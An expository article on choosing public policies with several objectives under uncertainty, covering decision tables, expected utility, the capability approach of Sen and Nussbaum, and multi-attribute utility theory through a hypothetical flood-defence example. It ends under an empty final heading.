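# Choosing public policies with several objectives under uncertainty: the capability approach and the aggregation of objectives

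## What does a policy maker decide when there are several aims and an uncertain future?

A policy maker decides under uncertainty when they must act before knowing how things will turn out, and with multiple objectives when the policy serves several aims, such as health, safety and income, that no single number can measure. Decision theory has a standard way to treat the uncertainty, while welfare economists have long argued about the aims. In the capability approach, which the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen began in the 1970s, the aim is what people are able to do and to be. This makes the uncertainty harder to handle, because a policy then leads to a range of options for each citizen rather than the one outcome assumed in the standard theory.

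### The decision table

Decision theorists lay out such a choice as a table. Each row is an act, an option the policy maker can choose. Each column is a state of the world, one of several ways things may turn out that the policy maker does not control. Exactly one state will occur. Each state has a probability above zero, and the probabilities add up to 1. Each cell gives the consequence of the row's act in the column's state.

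In a hypothetical town on a river that floods in some years, the council is choosing between a flood wall and a floodplain park, which is low ground that takes in water during a flood and is otherwise used for walking and sport. A contractor has also offered a movable barrier. The council scores the result for a typical household from 0 to 10 on health and on income, listed in that order, and puts the chance of a flood at 0.2.

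| Act | Dry year (probability 0.8) | Flood year (probability 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood wall | (5, 7) | (5, 6) |
| Floodplain park | (8, 6) | (4, 3) |
| Movable barrier | (5, 6) | (3, 5) |

In the capability literature, a being-vector is a list of numbers, one for each dimension of welfare, such as (5, 7). One being-vector dominates another if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Weak dominance also allows the two to be equal on every dimension.

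The wall dominates the barrier in both columns of the table. In a dry year it gives the same health and more income, and in a flood year it gives more of both. The council can therefore rule out the barrier without knowing how much income a point of health is worth or how likely a flood is. The wall also dominates the park in a flood year, but in a dry year the park is better for health and the wall for income, so neither dominates the other overall.

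The Pareto frontier of a set consists of the members that no other member dominates. In the dry-year column, the frontier is (5, 7) and (8, 6), and in the flood-year column it is only (5, 6). We can apply the same test to whole acts by treating each row as one list of four numbers. The wall and the park are then on the frontier.

### Expected utility with a single aim

If the council had only one aim, probabilities would be enough to finish the job. The standard rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage put on an axiomatic footing in 1954, gives each consequence a number called its utility, multiplies that number by the probability of the state, and adds up the results. For an act *f* and states *s₁* to *sₙ*:

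EU(*f*) = *p*(*s₁*) · *u*(*f*(*s₁*)) + … + *p*(*sₙ*) · *u*(*f*(*sₙ*))

The policy maker should then choose the act with the highest total.

*A framework for expected capability sets*, by Fayard, Rios Insua and Tsoukiàs, uses an act with utilities of 8, 3, 4 and 5.5 in four states. If the states are equally likely, its expected utility is 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 5.5 = 5.125, which is higher than that of an act that yields 5 in every state. If the probabilities are instead 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, its expected utility falls to 4.3 and the constant act is better. Whatever the probabilities, the first act's expected utility lies between 3 and 8, its lowest and highest utilities in the four states.

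The numbers that this formula averages over states must come from a utility function. A value function measures how good an outcome is when it is certain, while a utility function also reflects the decision maker's attitude to risk. Tsoukiàs, in *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology*, gives the example of a patient who faces several possible diagnoses and several treatments. The analyst first builds the patient's value function on the outcomes, then uses it to define a utility function that accounts for the uncertainty. The recommended treatment is the one with the highest expected utility.

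Suppose the council gives a value of 100 to no flood damage, 50 to moderate damage and 0 to severe damage, because it judges that going from severe to moderate damage is as large an improvement as going from moderate to none. The council is cautious, and is indifferent between moderate damage for certain and a gamble with an 80% chance of no damage and a 20% chance of severe damage. On a utility scale from 0 for severe damage to 1 for no damage, moderate damage therefore has a utility of 0.8. Suppose the council must then choose between moderate damage for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of no damage and a 40% chance of severe damage. The gamble has an average value of 60, which is more than the 50 for moderate damage, but its expected utility is only 0.6, which is less than 0.8. An analyst who compared average values would therefore advise the council to take a risk it does not want.

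Even with proper utilities on each scale, averaging over the two states doesn't settle the town's choice. The wall averages 5 for health and 6.8 for income, and the park 7.2 for health and 5.4 for income. These averages account for the uncertain weather, but the park is still better for health and the wall for income. A single utility function covering both aims would rank the two options, but Fayard and colleagues object to its assumptions that citizens are all alike and that each responds in the same way to welfare and to risk. They add that the usual measures of private wealth miss much of what common resources contribute to people's lives.

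### From resources to capability sets

Sen's starting point is that equal resources do not give people equal lives. Sen (1987), in *Freedom of Choice*, describes two people who own identical bicycles but differ greatly in their ability to move about because one is disabled. Likewise, a person with a high metabolic rate needs more food, and so more income, to be as well nourished as someone else.

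Functionings are things a person does or is, such as moving about freely or being well nourished. Conversion factors are the conditions that determine how far a person can turn resources into functionings. In *Capability Theory inspired tools for aiding policy design*, Fayard, Mazri and Tsoukiàs follow the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns in sorting these factors into personal, social and environmental ones. Metabolism is a personal factor, a custom that keeps women from voting is a social one, and climate is an environmental one.

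Countries can rank differently by resources than by functionings. Sen cites figures for 1984 in which South Africa had a gross national product of $2,340 per head and a life expectancy of 54 years, while Sri Lanka had $360 and 70 years, and China $310 and 69 years. Life expectancy measures what people achieve rather than what they are free to achieve, but Sen still uses it as a guide to freedom, reasoning that people who have the option of living longer nearly always take it.

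That shortcut fails for most functionings because people often choose not to do things they could do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives voting as an example. A woman with a legal right to vote has the formal freedom but not the capability if she lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no means of getting there. Someone who can easily reach the station but stays at home has the capability without the functioning.

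A person's capability set contains all the being-vectors that the person could reach, given their resources and conversion factors. The person chooses one of these vectors. Crooked Timber's *Functionings and capabilities* (2014) points out that in Sen's earliest work each person had only one "capability", which meant the whole set. Later writers often use "capabilities" to mean particular things a person is able to do or be.

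Fayard and colleagues repeat a case of Sen's from 1985 that shows why a policy maker should care about the options a person does not take. A citizen has several options and considers *b* the best. If every option except *b* disappears, the citizen still ends up with *b* but has lost the freedom to choose otherwise. In standard consumer theory, removing the bundles that a shopper can afford but does not pick leaves the shopper exactly as well off, because only the chosen bundle counts.

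Sen grants that this is a reasonable conclusion for anyone who attaches no importance to choice as such. He rejects the further claim that the person's freedom has not changed. How much freedom someone has is a separate question from how much that freedom matters to their well-being or to the good of society. The case does not by itself prove that unchosen options have value of their own, and an economist who cares only about results can agree that the person's freedom has changed without thinking that the change matters.

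A more practical reason to keep the other options open is that the council does not know which households prefer *b*. If it offers only *b*, the choice will suit some households but not others. Fayard and colleagues refuse to predict what citizens will choose, both because the policy maker may not know their preferences and because, even if it did, it should not dictate a way of life.

Losing an option changes the household's Pareto frontier only if no other available option dominates it. Let *b* be (8, 6). If the household also had (9, 4) and loses it, the frontier changes because a health level of 9 is now out of reach. If the lost option was (7, 5), which *b* dominates, the frontier does not change, though the household has one option fewer.

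### When each cell holds a set

The first table quietly assumed that the council knew what each household would do. Suppose instead that a household can trade income against health, for instance by taking on or giving up overtime. Each cell then holds a capability set:

| Act | Dry year (probability 0.8) | Flood year (probability 0.2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flood wall | {(5, 7), (7, 4)} | {(5, 6), (6, 4)} |
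| Floodplain park | {(8, 6), (9, 4)} | {(4, 3), (2, 5)} |

The council picks a row before the state is known. The weather then determines the column, and the household, knowing the state, picks one being-vector from that cell. Households with different resources or conversion factors face different sets of being-vectors, so strictly each needs its own table. A real cell may hold infinitely many being-vectors.

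In the framework of Fayard and colleagues, the council assumes that the welfare dimensions cover everything relevant to the households' choices, and that households prefer more of each dimension to less. These assumptions imply that households will choose a point on the Pareto frontier of their set, but they don't determine which one. The choice of dimensions therefore matters a good deal, since a dimension that the council leaves out cannot affect the result.

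Dominance still gives some guidance. In a flood year, the wall's (5, 6) is better on both dimensions than either option under the park. In a dry year, the park's (8, 6) beats the wall's (7, 4), but the wall also offers an income of 7, which no option under the park matches. As with single outcomes, the council can't choose between the wall and the park by dominance alone.

Expected utility cannot be used here, because the formula multiplies a probability by a number and the cell now contains a set of being-vectors. The council could score every being-vector and keep only the best score in each cell, but it would then be deciding on the household's behalf how health trades against income. Fayard and colleagues conclude that the policy maker needs an expected Pareto frontier instead of an expected utility. They propose two ways of averaging sets to get it, both of which reduce to ordinary expected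 utility when there is one dimension and each cell holds a single outcome.

### Decision aiding

A town council is unlikely to draw up such a table by itself. In decision aiding, an analyst uses formal models to help a client reach a recommendation. The client is whoever asks for help, and need not be the person who finally decides. Tsoukiàs divides the work into four products, which are a representation of the problem situation, a problem formulation, an evaluation model and a final recommendation. The decision table is part of the evaluation model. Questions such as who has the problem, who decides and who will bear the consequences come earlier. An analyst who skips them may solve a problem that the client does not have. Tsoukiàs imagines a patient who turns out to need a long vacation, which was not on the list of treatments. The town might likewise discover that the real issue is whether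 to keep building houses by the river.

In their earlier paper, Fayard and colleagues set three requirements for this work: the analyst should handle information in a meaningful way, the recommendation should be useful to the client, and its use should be legitimate in the decision process it serves.

A calculation is meaningful only if it suits what the numbers measure. Suppose residents rate their health only as good, fair or poor. If the council codes these ratings as 10, 2 and 1, an even chance of good or poor health averages 5.5 and beats a certainty of fair health, which scores 2. If it codes them as 10, 8 and 1, the average is still 5.5, but fair health scores 8 and wins. The ratings give no reason to prefer either coding, so the council cannot use the average to choose between the two options.

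Advice is useful if it answers the client's question and the client can act on it. A model can pass both tests and still fail in practice. In *What is legitimate Decision Support?*, Meinard and Tsoukiàs describe a study that the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, carried out for New York around 1970 on where to place fire stations. The study succeeded technically, but disputes with politicians and trade unions greatly reduced the effect of its solutions.

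Public policy is especially vulnerable to this kind of failure. Tsoukias, Montibeller and colleagues (2013), in *Policy analytics*, point out that it uses public resources, involves many parties and has effects that extend beyond the policy maker's time horizon. The parties may also interpret the same figure in opposite ways. For example, a long average hospital stay can look wasteful where patients pay for their care but thorough where the state pays.

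For Meinard and Tsoukiàs, support is legitimate only if its justification convinces the people the analyst is addressing. The analyst must also have sought as many and as varied counterarguments as possible. A flood study that consulted only the households behind the planned wall would fail the second condition, even if those households found it persuasive.

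## Where do the objectives come from in the capability approach?

The town council scored its acts on health and income without explaining why it chose those two. Income is an odd choice for a capability theorist, since it is a resource and not a functioning. The council needs a reason to measure what people are able to do and be instead of how happy or rich they are. It also has to decide which abilities to count, because a full list of the things people can do would be endless.

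### The case against utility and resources

In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) tests several measures of advantage on one problem. A planner has a fixed income to divide between two people, one of whom is disabled and gets half as much utility as the other from any given income. Utility here means happiness or satisfied desire and does not reflect attitudes to risk.

Suppose there are 100 units of income, and that *x* units give the disabled person √*x* units of utility and the other person 2√*x*. A utilitarian planner, who wants the largest total utility, shifts income towards whoever would gain more from the next unit, until the disabled person has 20 units and the other has 80. The disabled person ends up with less income because the same income gives him less utility. Sen does not claim that this always happens. If an extra unit helped the disabled person more than it helped the other,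 the utilitarian would favour him.

The planner could equalise utility instead, which gives the disabled person 80 units of income. But suppose he has a cheerful temperament that adds 10 units of utility whatever his income. Equalising utility then gives him only 36 units of income, less than half as much, although he finds it as hard to get about as before.

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a measure that ignores temperament. He compared people by their primary goods, which are things any rational person would want, such as rights, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. If income is the only primary good in question, an even split makes the two people equally well off by this measure.

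| Planner's aim | Income of disabled person | Income of other person |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest total utility | 20 | 80 |
| Equal utility | 80 | 20 |
| Equal utility, disabled person cheerful | 36 | 64 |
| Equal primary goods (income only) | 50 | 50 |
| Equal ability to get about, equal income left over | 65 | 35 |

The last row assumes that a vehicle costing 30 units would let the disabled person get around as easily as the other person. The planner pays for the vehicle and splits the remaining 70 units equally, regardless of anyone's mood.

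Rawls's measure has an advantage over equal utility, because it gives a person who needs champagne to be content no claim to extra income. Its weakness is that it gives the disabled person no extra claim either. Rawls set such cases aside because he thought they can distract our moral judgement. Sen replies that the problem affects far more than a few hard cases, since needs also vary with climate, working conditions and body size. Lowry (2018) argues that Sen's approach has the advantage of being able to acknowledge more inequalities, because a theory must acknowledge an inequality before it can help anyone decide whether it is unfair.

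Extra income may not be the right remedy anyway. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum points out that wheelchair athletes finish marathons faster than runners do. Wheelchair users have trouble getting about in daily life mostly because of a lack of ramps and bus lifts, which one person can't buy. A council that measured only incomes would have no reason to check whether these were missing.

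A further argument against utility is that people adapt to hardship. *The Standard of Living* (Sen, 1985) describes someone who is poor, overworked and ill but has learned through social conditioning to be satisfied. In a satisfaction survey, this person would score as high as someone healthy and rested. Measuring desires doesn't help, because people often stop wanting what they have no hope of getting. Sen still counts happiness as one of the things that make a life go well, but not the only one.

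A utilitarian may object that it is paternalistic to overrule a contented person. Sen replies that being satisfied differs from judging that one's life is good. People can say that they still value something they have learned to be happy without, and a council that provides it is following their judgement. The council is paternalistic only if it overrides what people value. This reply is good in principle, but long deprivation can shape people's considered judgements as well as their moods. If the council attributed every answer it disliked to adaptation, though, it could never learn that it was wrong.

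Income is an inadequate measure of what people are able to do because, as the metabolism example showed, some people need more of it than others to be equally well nourished. Sen adds that the income a person needs also depends on customs. Adam Smith observed that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame vary between societies. The same ability can therefore cost more in a richer country, so a poverty line may have to rise with average income even when the abilities it is based on stay the same.

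The council can keep income in its table as a rough measure of households' living conditions if they all need similar amounts of money to live equally well. If chronically ill residents need far more, the council should score living conditions such as nourishment and housing directly.

### Which capabilities should count?

Nussbaum starts from human dignity and works out what a life worthy of it requires. She arrives at ten central capabilities:

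1. Life of a normal length
2. Bodily health, including nourishment and shelter
3. Bodily integrity, including free movement and safety from assault
4. Senses, imagination and thought
5. Emotions, including love, grief and freedom from crippling fear
6. Practical reason, or being able to reflect on and plan one's own life
7. Affiliation with others, on terms of equal worth
8. Living in relation to animals, plants and nature
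9. Play
10. Control over one's environment, through political participation, property and work

In her view, a just society guarantees every person at least a threshold level of all ten, and cannot make up for neglecting one by providing more of another. If the council accepted this, it would have to reject an act that left some residents below the threshold for health, however much the act raised incomes.

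Nussbaum's best argument for a list of capabilities is that freedoms conflict, so anyone who wants to promote freedom has to say which ones. A factory's freedom to pollute limits its neighbours' freedom to enjoy clean air. How much people want a freedom doesn't determine how important it is. Motorcyclists might pay a good deal to ride without helmets, while many citizens would pay little to keep the vote, but Nussbaum regards only the vote as a basic entitlement. She also thinks Sen should not leave the choice to each society's existing preferences, because he has himself shown how injustice distorts them.

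A list that one philosopher proposes for the whole world can seem paternalistic. Nussbaum replies that governments should secure the capability and leave the functioning to each person. For example, the Amish, who believe it is wrong to take part in politics, can support everyone's right to vote, though they would object to compulsory voting. She also words the items abstractly so that each country can fill in the details, and she expects to revise the list. Under her approach, people don't have to use a capability they don't want, but they may still have to pay taxes to provide it for others.

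Sen (2005), in *Human Rights and Capabilities*, accepts lists of capabilities and has used several, but he objects to theorists fixing a single list for every society and purpose, because any capability left off it would get a weight of zero in every evaluation. The right list depends on its use. The Human Development Index, which he helped to design, covers very few capabilities because it had to work with available statistics. The right list also changes with conditions. It made sense for India to concentrate on basic education and health in 1947, but internet access has since become important there. Debate can also reveal capabilities that earlier lists missed, as when feminist economists drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles.

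Sen judges a list of capabilities by whether it survives open and informed public discussion, including criticism from outside the society. Some critics call this under-specified because it doesn't tell a council what to measure. Fayard and colleagues see the gap as an advantage in decision aiding, because the analyst can settle the dimensions with the people involved. This works well if everyone gets a hearing. But if a town has never listened to its disabled residents, its discussion may leave out the capabilities they lack, and Nussbaum's list gives them something to appeal to. Claassen (2011), in *Making Capability Lists*, also argues for settling the list by philosophical theory instead of democratic deliberation.

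*Valuing Freedoms* (2002), by the development economist Sabina Alkire, offers a procedure that builds on the work of the legal philosopher John Finnis. The analyst asks people why they do what they do, and keeps asking until they reach reasons that need no further reason, such as life, knowledge or friendship. Alkire applied the procedure to three small projects in Pakistan, on goat-rearing, women's literacy and rose cultivation. It lets participants report benefits that an outside analyst would not have thought to measure, and its broad categories prompt them to consider parts of life they might otherwise forget. In later work, Alkire found that researchers usually choose dimensions on the basis of existing data, their own assumptions, a public consensus such as human rights, participatory discussion, or evidence about what people value. She urged them to state which they had used.

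The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns, in a 2003 article on gender inequality, sets conditions that any list should meet. Its makers should state it explicitly, defend it, justify the method behind it, and choose a level of detail that suits its use. They should include every important element and avoid items that reduce to others. Robeyns also asks them to write an ideal list before a feasible one. If the council started from the figures it already had, people could easily overlook what was missing. With two lists, they could see, for example, that the council left out time for caring work because it had no data, and press it to collect them.

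All of these writers count capabilities person by person, which some critics find too individualistic because people live in families and communities and depend on shared resources. But looking only at groups can hide serious injustice. Sen notes that in India, figures for family income show little about who within the family gets the food, whereas direct evidence showed more signs of undernourishment among rural girls than boys, sometimes in the same family. The council's "typical household" could hide the same pattern. Robeyns adds that someone can believe that only individuals ultimately matter without believing that they exist apart from their social relations. The critics are still right about shared resources, since how much one resident gains from the park depends on how crowded it is. The council therefore can't score residents one at a time without making assumptions about what the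 others will do.

### Turning a capability into an objective

Ralph Keeney's *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992) distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter for their own sake in the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help achieve something else. To tell them apart, the analyst keeps asking the client why each objective is important. Asked why it wants more buses, the council would presumably answer that residents could then reach more places.

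Sen similarly distinguishes objects of value from things that affect life only through those objects. One way to apply this distinction is to hold everything else fixed. For example, suppose a resident can't leave home, but her food, doctor and friends all come to her. If she would still be better off being able to go out, mobility is an end as well as a means. Keeney looks for ends in what the client values, so a council might list its own budget as a fundamental objective, whereas capability theorists look for ends in citizens' lives.

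Treating a means as an end can keep bad options under consideration. Suppose one transport plan scores 6 for health and 6 for mobility, and another scores 5 for each, so the first dominates the second. If the council adds the number of bus services as a third dimension, with 8 for the first plan and 10 for the second, neither plan dominates, and the worse plan stays under consideration only because it runs more buses.

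Double counting can change which plan wins when the council adds up scores. For example, one plan might score 6 for health and 4 for mobility, while another scores 4 and 7. With equal weights, the second plan wins by 11 to 10. If the council then adds access to health care and gives it the same scores as health, because the two measure much the same thing, the first plan wins by 16 to 15. Double counting does not affect dominance, since a copy of an existing dimension cannot change which options dominate which.

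### From "being mobile" to a number

Being mobile is too vague to score until the council specifies which places residents should be able to reach. Suppose residents at public meetings name ten ordinary destinations, including a grocery, the clinic, the railway station, the polling station and the park. The council gives each resident one point for every destination they could reach and return from during opening hours, within 45 minutes each way, at a fare they can afford and without having to ask for a favour. If the council gave the clinic five points for its medical benefits and also scored health separately, it would count those benefits twice.

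| Resident | Destinations visited last week | Destinations within reach now | Within reach if buses had lifts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana, who drives but likes staying at home | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Ben, who uses a wheelchair | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Carla, who works while the buses run | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A travel survey would record only the first column of figures. It would put Carla ahead of Ana, and would show no benefit from the lifts if Ben kept visiting the same three places. Most applied work on capabilities, including much of the work on poverty indices, has this problem. Fayard and colleagues find that it mostly measures functionings. They think this makes sense for something like undernourishment, which people rarely choose, but it makes much less sense for mobility.

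The council can find out what is within residents' reach by checking timetables, fares and step-free routes, or by asking residents what they would be able to do, as some health questionnaires do. Adaptation may distort the answers, since someone who gave up on the railway station years ago might not know that it now has a ramp. Using both methods would expose such errors but cost more. Fayard and colleagues accept that capability data cost more to collect than income data.

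The count ranks residents by mobility, but it doesn't measure how much each extra destination is worth. Residents might judge that going from no destinations to three is as large an improvement as going from three to ten. On a value scale from 0 to 100, three destinations would then score 50. An even chance of reaching none or all ten averages five destinations, but its average value is 50, the same as reaching three for certain. As with flood damage, the council would still need a utility function to rank such gambles.

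The count also doesn't show which destinations a resident can combine. Someone who can afford any one of the fares may not be able to afford them all in the same week. A capability set must reflect those limits, so the council needs the score for each feasible way of spending the week as well as the total number of places within reach.

### When a dimension is missing

Sen observes that when Mahatma Gandhi fasted in protest against British rule, he was no better nourished than a famine victim, though he had the freedom to eat and the victim did not. An analyst who recorded only nourishment would see no difference. Sen suggests either comparing the options each person had or describing functionings more fully, with fasting defined as going without food when one could eat.

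Fayard and colleagues use a political fast to show what happens when an analyst leaves out a dimension. Suppose eating scores 8 for nourishment and 8 for health, and fasting scores 2 and 4. Eating dominates fasting, so the person fasting seems to be choosing irrationally. Adding political expression, with a score of 3 for eating and 9 for fasting, changes the options to (8, 8, 3) and (2, 4, 9), which are both on the Pareto frontier.

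The mistake affects policy as well as the analyst's opinion of the person fasting. If a government made such protests impossible, the two-dimensional frontier would still be (8, 8), and the policy would seem to take nothing from citizens. With the third dimension included, the policy removes (2, 4, 9) from the frontier. Adding a dimension can put options on the frontier, as it does here, but it removes an option only when another ties with it on all the old dimensions and beats it on the new one.

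The council can check for gaps by starting from the policy. Fayard and colleagues give the example of turning derelict land into a park. The analyst first lists the resources the policy changes, then the activities that use them, such as running, reading on a bench or meeting friends. The analyst then identifies the parts of welfare those activities affect, here leisure and health, and adds other activities that strongly affect them, such as using a sports centre, along with the money those activities require. The analyst stops when the model seems good enough for the decision.

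Nussbaum's list is a useful second check because it does not depend on what the analyst happened to think of. Going through it, the council might notice that its scores leave out residents' fear of the next flood, or the friendships that would suffer if families had to move to make way for the park.

Fayard and colleagues concede that no model can include everything that might affect a citizen's choice, so any frontier is an approximation. Adding dimensions freely would not solve this, because with enough of them almost every act is best on at least one, and dominance rules out very little. An analyst could also justify any act by inventing a dimension on which it scores well. The council can guard against this by defending its list of dimensions in public before it scores the acts, and by giving a reason, independent of which act benefits, for any dimension it adds later.

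## How do standard methods combine several objectives under uncertainty?

After the council has settled its dimensions, it still has to choose between the wall, which averages 5 for health and 6.8 for income, and the park, which averages 7.2 for health and 5.4 for income. Multi-attribute utility theory ranks such options by extending expected utility to outcomes with several dimensions. Peter Fishburn developed parts of it in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa wrote the standard account, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976). The theory requires a lot of information about the client's preferences. Other methods require less but often don't determine which option to choose.

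### Utility functions with several dimensions

In principle, the council needs a utility for every combination of health and income. With 11 levels on each scale there are 121 combinations, and with five dimensions 161,051. Nobody can supply that many judgements, so the analyst looks for regularities in the council's preferences that let a few judgements determine the rest.

The main regularity is utility independence. Health is utility independent of income if the council's ranking of gambles on health, with income held fixed, is the same at every income level. Suppose that at an income of 3, the council is indifferent between a health level of 4 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 10. If health is utility independent of income, the council must also be indifferent between them at an income of 7.

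If each dimension is utility independent of the other, the utility function must have a simple form, as Keeney (1975) explains in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*:

*u* = *k₁u₁* + *k₂u₂* + *K k₁k₂u₁u₂*

Here *u₁* is a utility function for health alone and *u₂* for income alone, each running from 0 at the worst level to 1 at the best. The form follows from the definition. At any given income, *u* must rank gambles on health as *u₁* does, so it must equal *u₁* times a positive number plus a constant, both of which may vary with income. The same is true with health and income swapped. If the worst outcome has a utility of 0, *u* can satisfy both conditions only if it is a sum of multiples of *u₁*, *u₂* and their product.

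The constant *k₁* is the utility of the best health combined with the worst income, and *k₂* is the utility of the worst health combined with the best income. The best level of both has a utility of 1, so *k₁* + *k₂* + *K k₁k₂* = 1, and therefore *K* = (1 − *k₁* − *k₂*) / (*k₁k₂*).

If *k₁* and *k₂* add up to 1, *K* is zero and the function is additive. This requires additive independence, a stronger condition under which the council cares only about the chances of each health level and each income level, not about which levels occur together. If *k₁* and *k₂* don't add up to 1, the function is multiplicative, and *K* is positive when the sum is less than 1 and negative when it is more than 1.

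With three or more dimensions, the client's trade-offs between certain pairs must also not depend on the levels of the other dimensions. The analyst then needs a utility function and a constant for each dimension, and finds *K* from 1 + *K* = (1 + *Kk₁*)(1 + *Kk₂*)…(1 + *Kkₙ*). *Multiplicative Utility Functions* points out that clients can check these conditions by considering only two dimensions at a time, and applies the conditions to a six-dimensional problem about Mexico City's airport.

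### Eliciting the weights

To find *u₁*, the analyst asks the council which health level, if guaranteed, would be as good as an even chance of the best or the worst level. That level has a utility of 0.5. Tamura (1986), in *Multiobjective Decision Making*, repeats the question to find the levels with utilities of 0.25 and 0.75, then fits a curve through the points.

To find *k₁*, the analyst offers the council a choice between (10, 0) for certain and a gamble that gives (10, 10) with probability *p* and (0, 0) otherwise. The gamble's expected utility is *p*, so *k₁* is the value of *p* at which the council is indifferent. A similar question about (0, 10) gives *k₂*.

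These constants, often called weights, depend on the ranges of the scales, so they don't measure how important health or income is in general. Suppose utility is additive, both weights are 0.5, and utility rises evenly along each scale. If the council redraws the income scale to run only from 3 to 7, moving from the bottom to the top of the new scale is worth 0.2, compared with 0.5 for health. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights become about 0.71 for health and 0.29 for income, although the council's preferences have not changed. The analyst therefore cannot use residents' ratings of how important income is if the question gave no range.

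People without technical training can answer the questions. Keeney questioned the nurse who ordered blood for a hospital in Cambridge, Massachusetts, about running out of blood and letting it expire. Her answers satisfied utility independence, and the resulting utility function seemed to represent her preferences reasonably well. In an earlier study that Keeney describes, twenty US Air Force pilots judged the safety of landings that differed in cloud ceiling, visibility and remaining fuel. The pilots also chose between landings in forty pairs, and the researchers found a satisfactory match between these choices and those implied by the pilots' utility functions.

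Tamura argues, however, that utility independence fails for consumption and the environment. When consumption is high, people hardly mind a slight loss of environmental quality, but their utility drops quickly as the environment nears its worst state. When consumption is low, utility falls at an even rate as the environment gets worse. Attitudes to environmental gambles therefore change with consumption, so the analyst has to assess utility curves at several levels of consumption and interpolate between them.

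### Risk across dimensions

Suppose a policy maker scores outcomes on two dimensions, each from 0 to 1. Act *f* gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability one half. Act *g* gives (1, 1) or (0, 0), also with probability one half each. Both acts offer an even chance of the best and worst level on each dimension, so no method that evaluates the dimensions one at a time can distinguish between the acts. Versions of this example go back at least to Raiffa's *Preferences for Multi-Attributed Alternatives* (1969).

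The expected utility of *f* is (*k₁* + *k₂*)/2, and that of *g* is always 0.5:

| *k₁* = *k₂* | *K* | Expected utility of *f* | Expected utility of *g* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | −0.56 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

In all three rows the dimensions have equal weight, but the ranking changes. Additive utility always ties the two acts, whatever the weights.

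Richard (1975), in *Multivariate Risk Aversion, Utility Independence and Separable Utility Functions*, defined a type of risk aversion that arises only with several dimensions. Someone with this aversion prefers a 50-50 gamble between doing well on only the first dimension and doing well on only the second to a 50-50 gamble between doing well on both and doing well on neither. Richard showed that of three common forms of utility function, only the multiplicative one with a negative *K* has this property. *A Note on Multivariate Risk and Separable Utility Functions* extends his results to a much wider class of functions.

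This attitude is separate from risk aversion on each dimension. The curves *u₁* and *u₂* don't affect the table, because every score in it is 0 or 1. A council could be risk-averse about both health and income and still prefer *g*.

Whether *K* should be negative depends on how the dimensions interact. If savings soften the effects of illness, income matters more when health is poor, which favours a negative *K*. If seriously ill people can do little with extra money, income matters more when health is good, which favours a positive *K*. Suppose the council can pay households a fixed sum either in years when their health is poor or in years when it is good, and both are equally likely. Average income is the same either way, so a council with an additive utility function would be indifferent. A council with a negative *K* would pay in the years of poor health, and one with a positive *K* would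 pay in the years of good health.

Whitmeyer (2026), in *Multidimensional Risk Made Easy*, studies rankings of risky acts that depend only on the probabilities of outcomes, respect dominance, and stay the same when an unrelated risk is added to both acts. Every such ranking can be expressed as an average of simpler evaluations. Each evaluation uses one set of weights to reduce the outcome to a single number *Z*, then evaluates *Z* by the formula (1/*a*) ln E[*e*^(*aZ*)], where E is the probability-weighted average and a negative *a* means risk aversion. Choices between outcomes that are certain reveal only the average of the weights, so they reveal little about attitudes to risk.

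For example, two planners may both give the dimensions equal weight under certainty and set *a* at −1. One combines the dimensions and then judges the risk, while the other judges the risk on each dimension and then combines the results:

| Planner | *f* | *g* | (0.5, 0.5) for certain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combines dimensions first | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Judges risk first | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

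The planners agree about every certain outcome but disagree about *f*. Whitmeyer cites Ke and Zhang (2025) on which of these orders people follow.

Whitmeyer's conditions are more restrictive than they look. They count a fixed sum of money as an unrelated risk, so a household's attitude to a gamble cannot change as the household gets richer. The formula also implies that a planner whose evaluations are all risk-averse never strictly prefers *g* to *f*. But if the two dimensions are the welfare of two neighbourhoods, a planner might reasonably prefer *g* because it always treats them equally.

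### When nobody agrees on the weights

The council may be unable to agree on the weights *k₁* and *k₂*, or unwilling to impose them on residents. The simplest alternative is to check whether one act has a higher expected utility than another on every dimension. If so, every additive utility function with positive weights ranks it higher. This method needs a utility function for each dimension but no weights. It doesn't settle the choice between the wall and the park, because each has the higher expected utility on one dimension.

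Dominance in averages is reliable only if utility is additive. Suppose *g* gives (0.9, 0.9) instead of (1, 1) in the good state. It then averages 0.45 on each dimension, against 0.5 for *f*, so *f* dominates it in averages. But with *k₁* = *k₂* = 0.4, the new *g* has the higher expected utility, 0.441 against 0.4 for *f*. Requiring dominance in every state avoids this mistake but rules out fewer acts.

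A council that accepts additivity can often agree on a range of weights. Danielson (2009), in *Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis for Complex Public Decisions*, notes that modern methods accept intervals and rankings in place of exact numbers. Unlike cost-benefit analysis, they also don't require putting a price on everything. If the council's scores are already utilities and *w* is the weight on health, the wall's expected utility is 5*w* + 6.8(1 − *w*) and the park's is 7.2*w* + 5.4(1 − *w*). The park is better whenever *w* is above about 0.39, so the councillors can choose it if they agree only that health should count for at least as much as income. Narrowing *w* down to between 0.3 and 0.6 would not be enough to decide, because the wall is better at the low end of that range and the park is better at the high end.

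Analysts sometimes report the share of possible weights under which each act comes first. *Simplified models for multi-criteria decision analysis under uncertainty* (Durbach 2010) does this for ways of saving electricity. The park comes first for 61% of the weights between 0 and 1. This is not the probability that the park is better, because it is calculated by treating all weights as equally plausible, which the council may have no reason to do.

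Additive weights also disadvantage balanced acts. Suppose three acts have averages of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. Neither of the first two acts dominates the third, but with weights that sum to 1, one of them always scores at least 5, while the third always scores 4 and so never comes first. A council that wants to avoid lopsided results would need a different form of utility function.

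### Sets of utility functions

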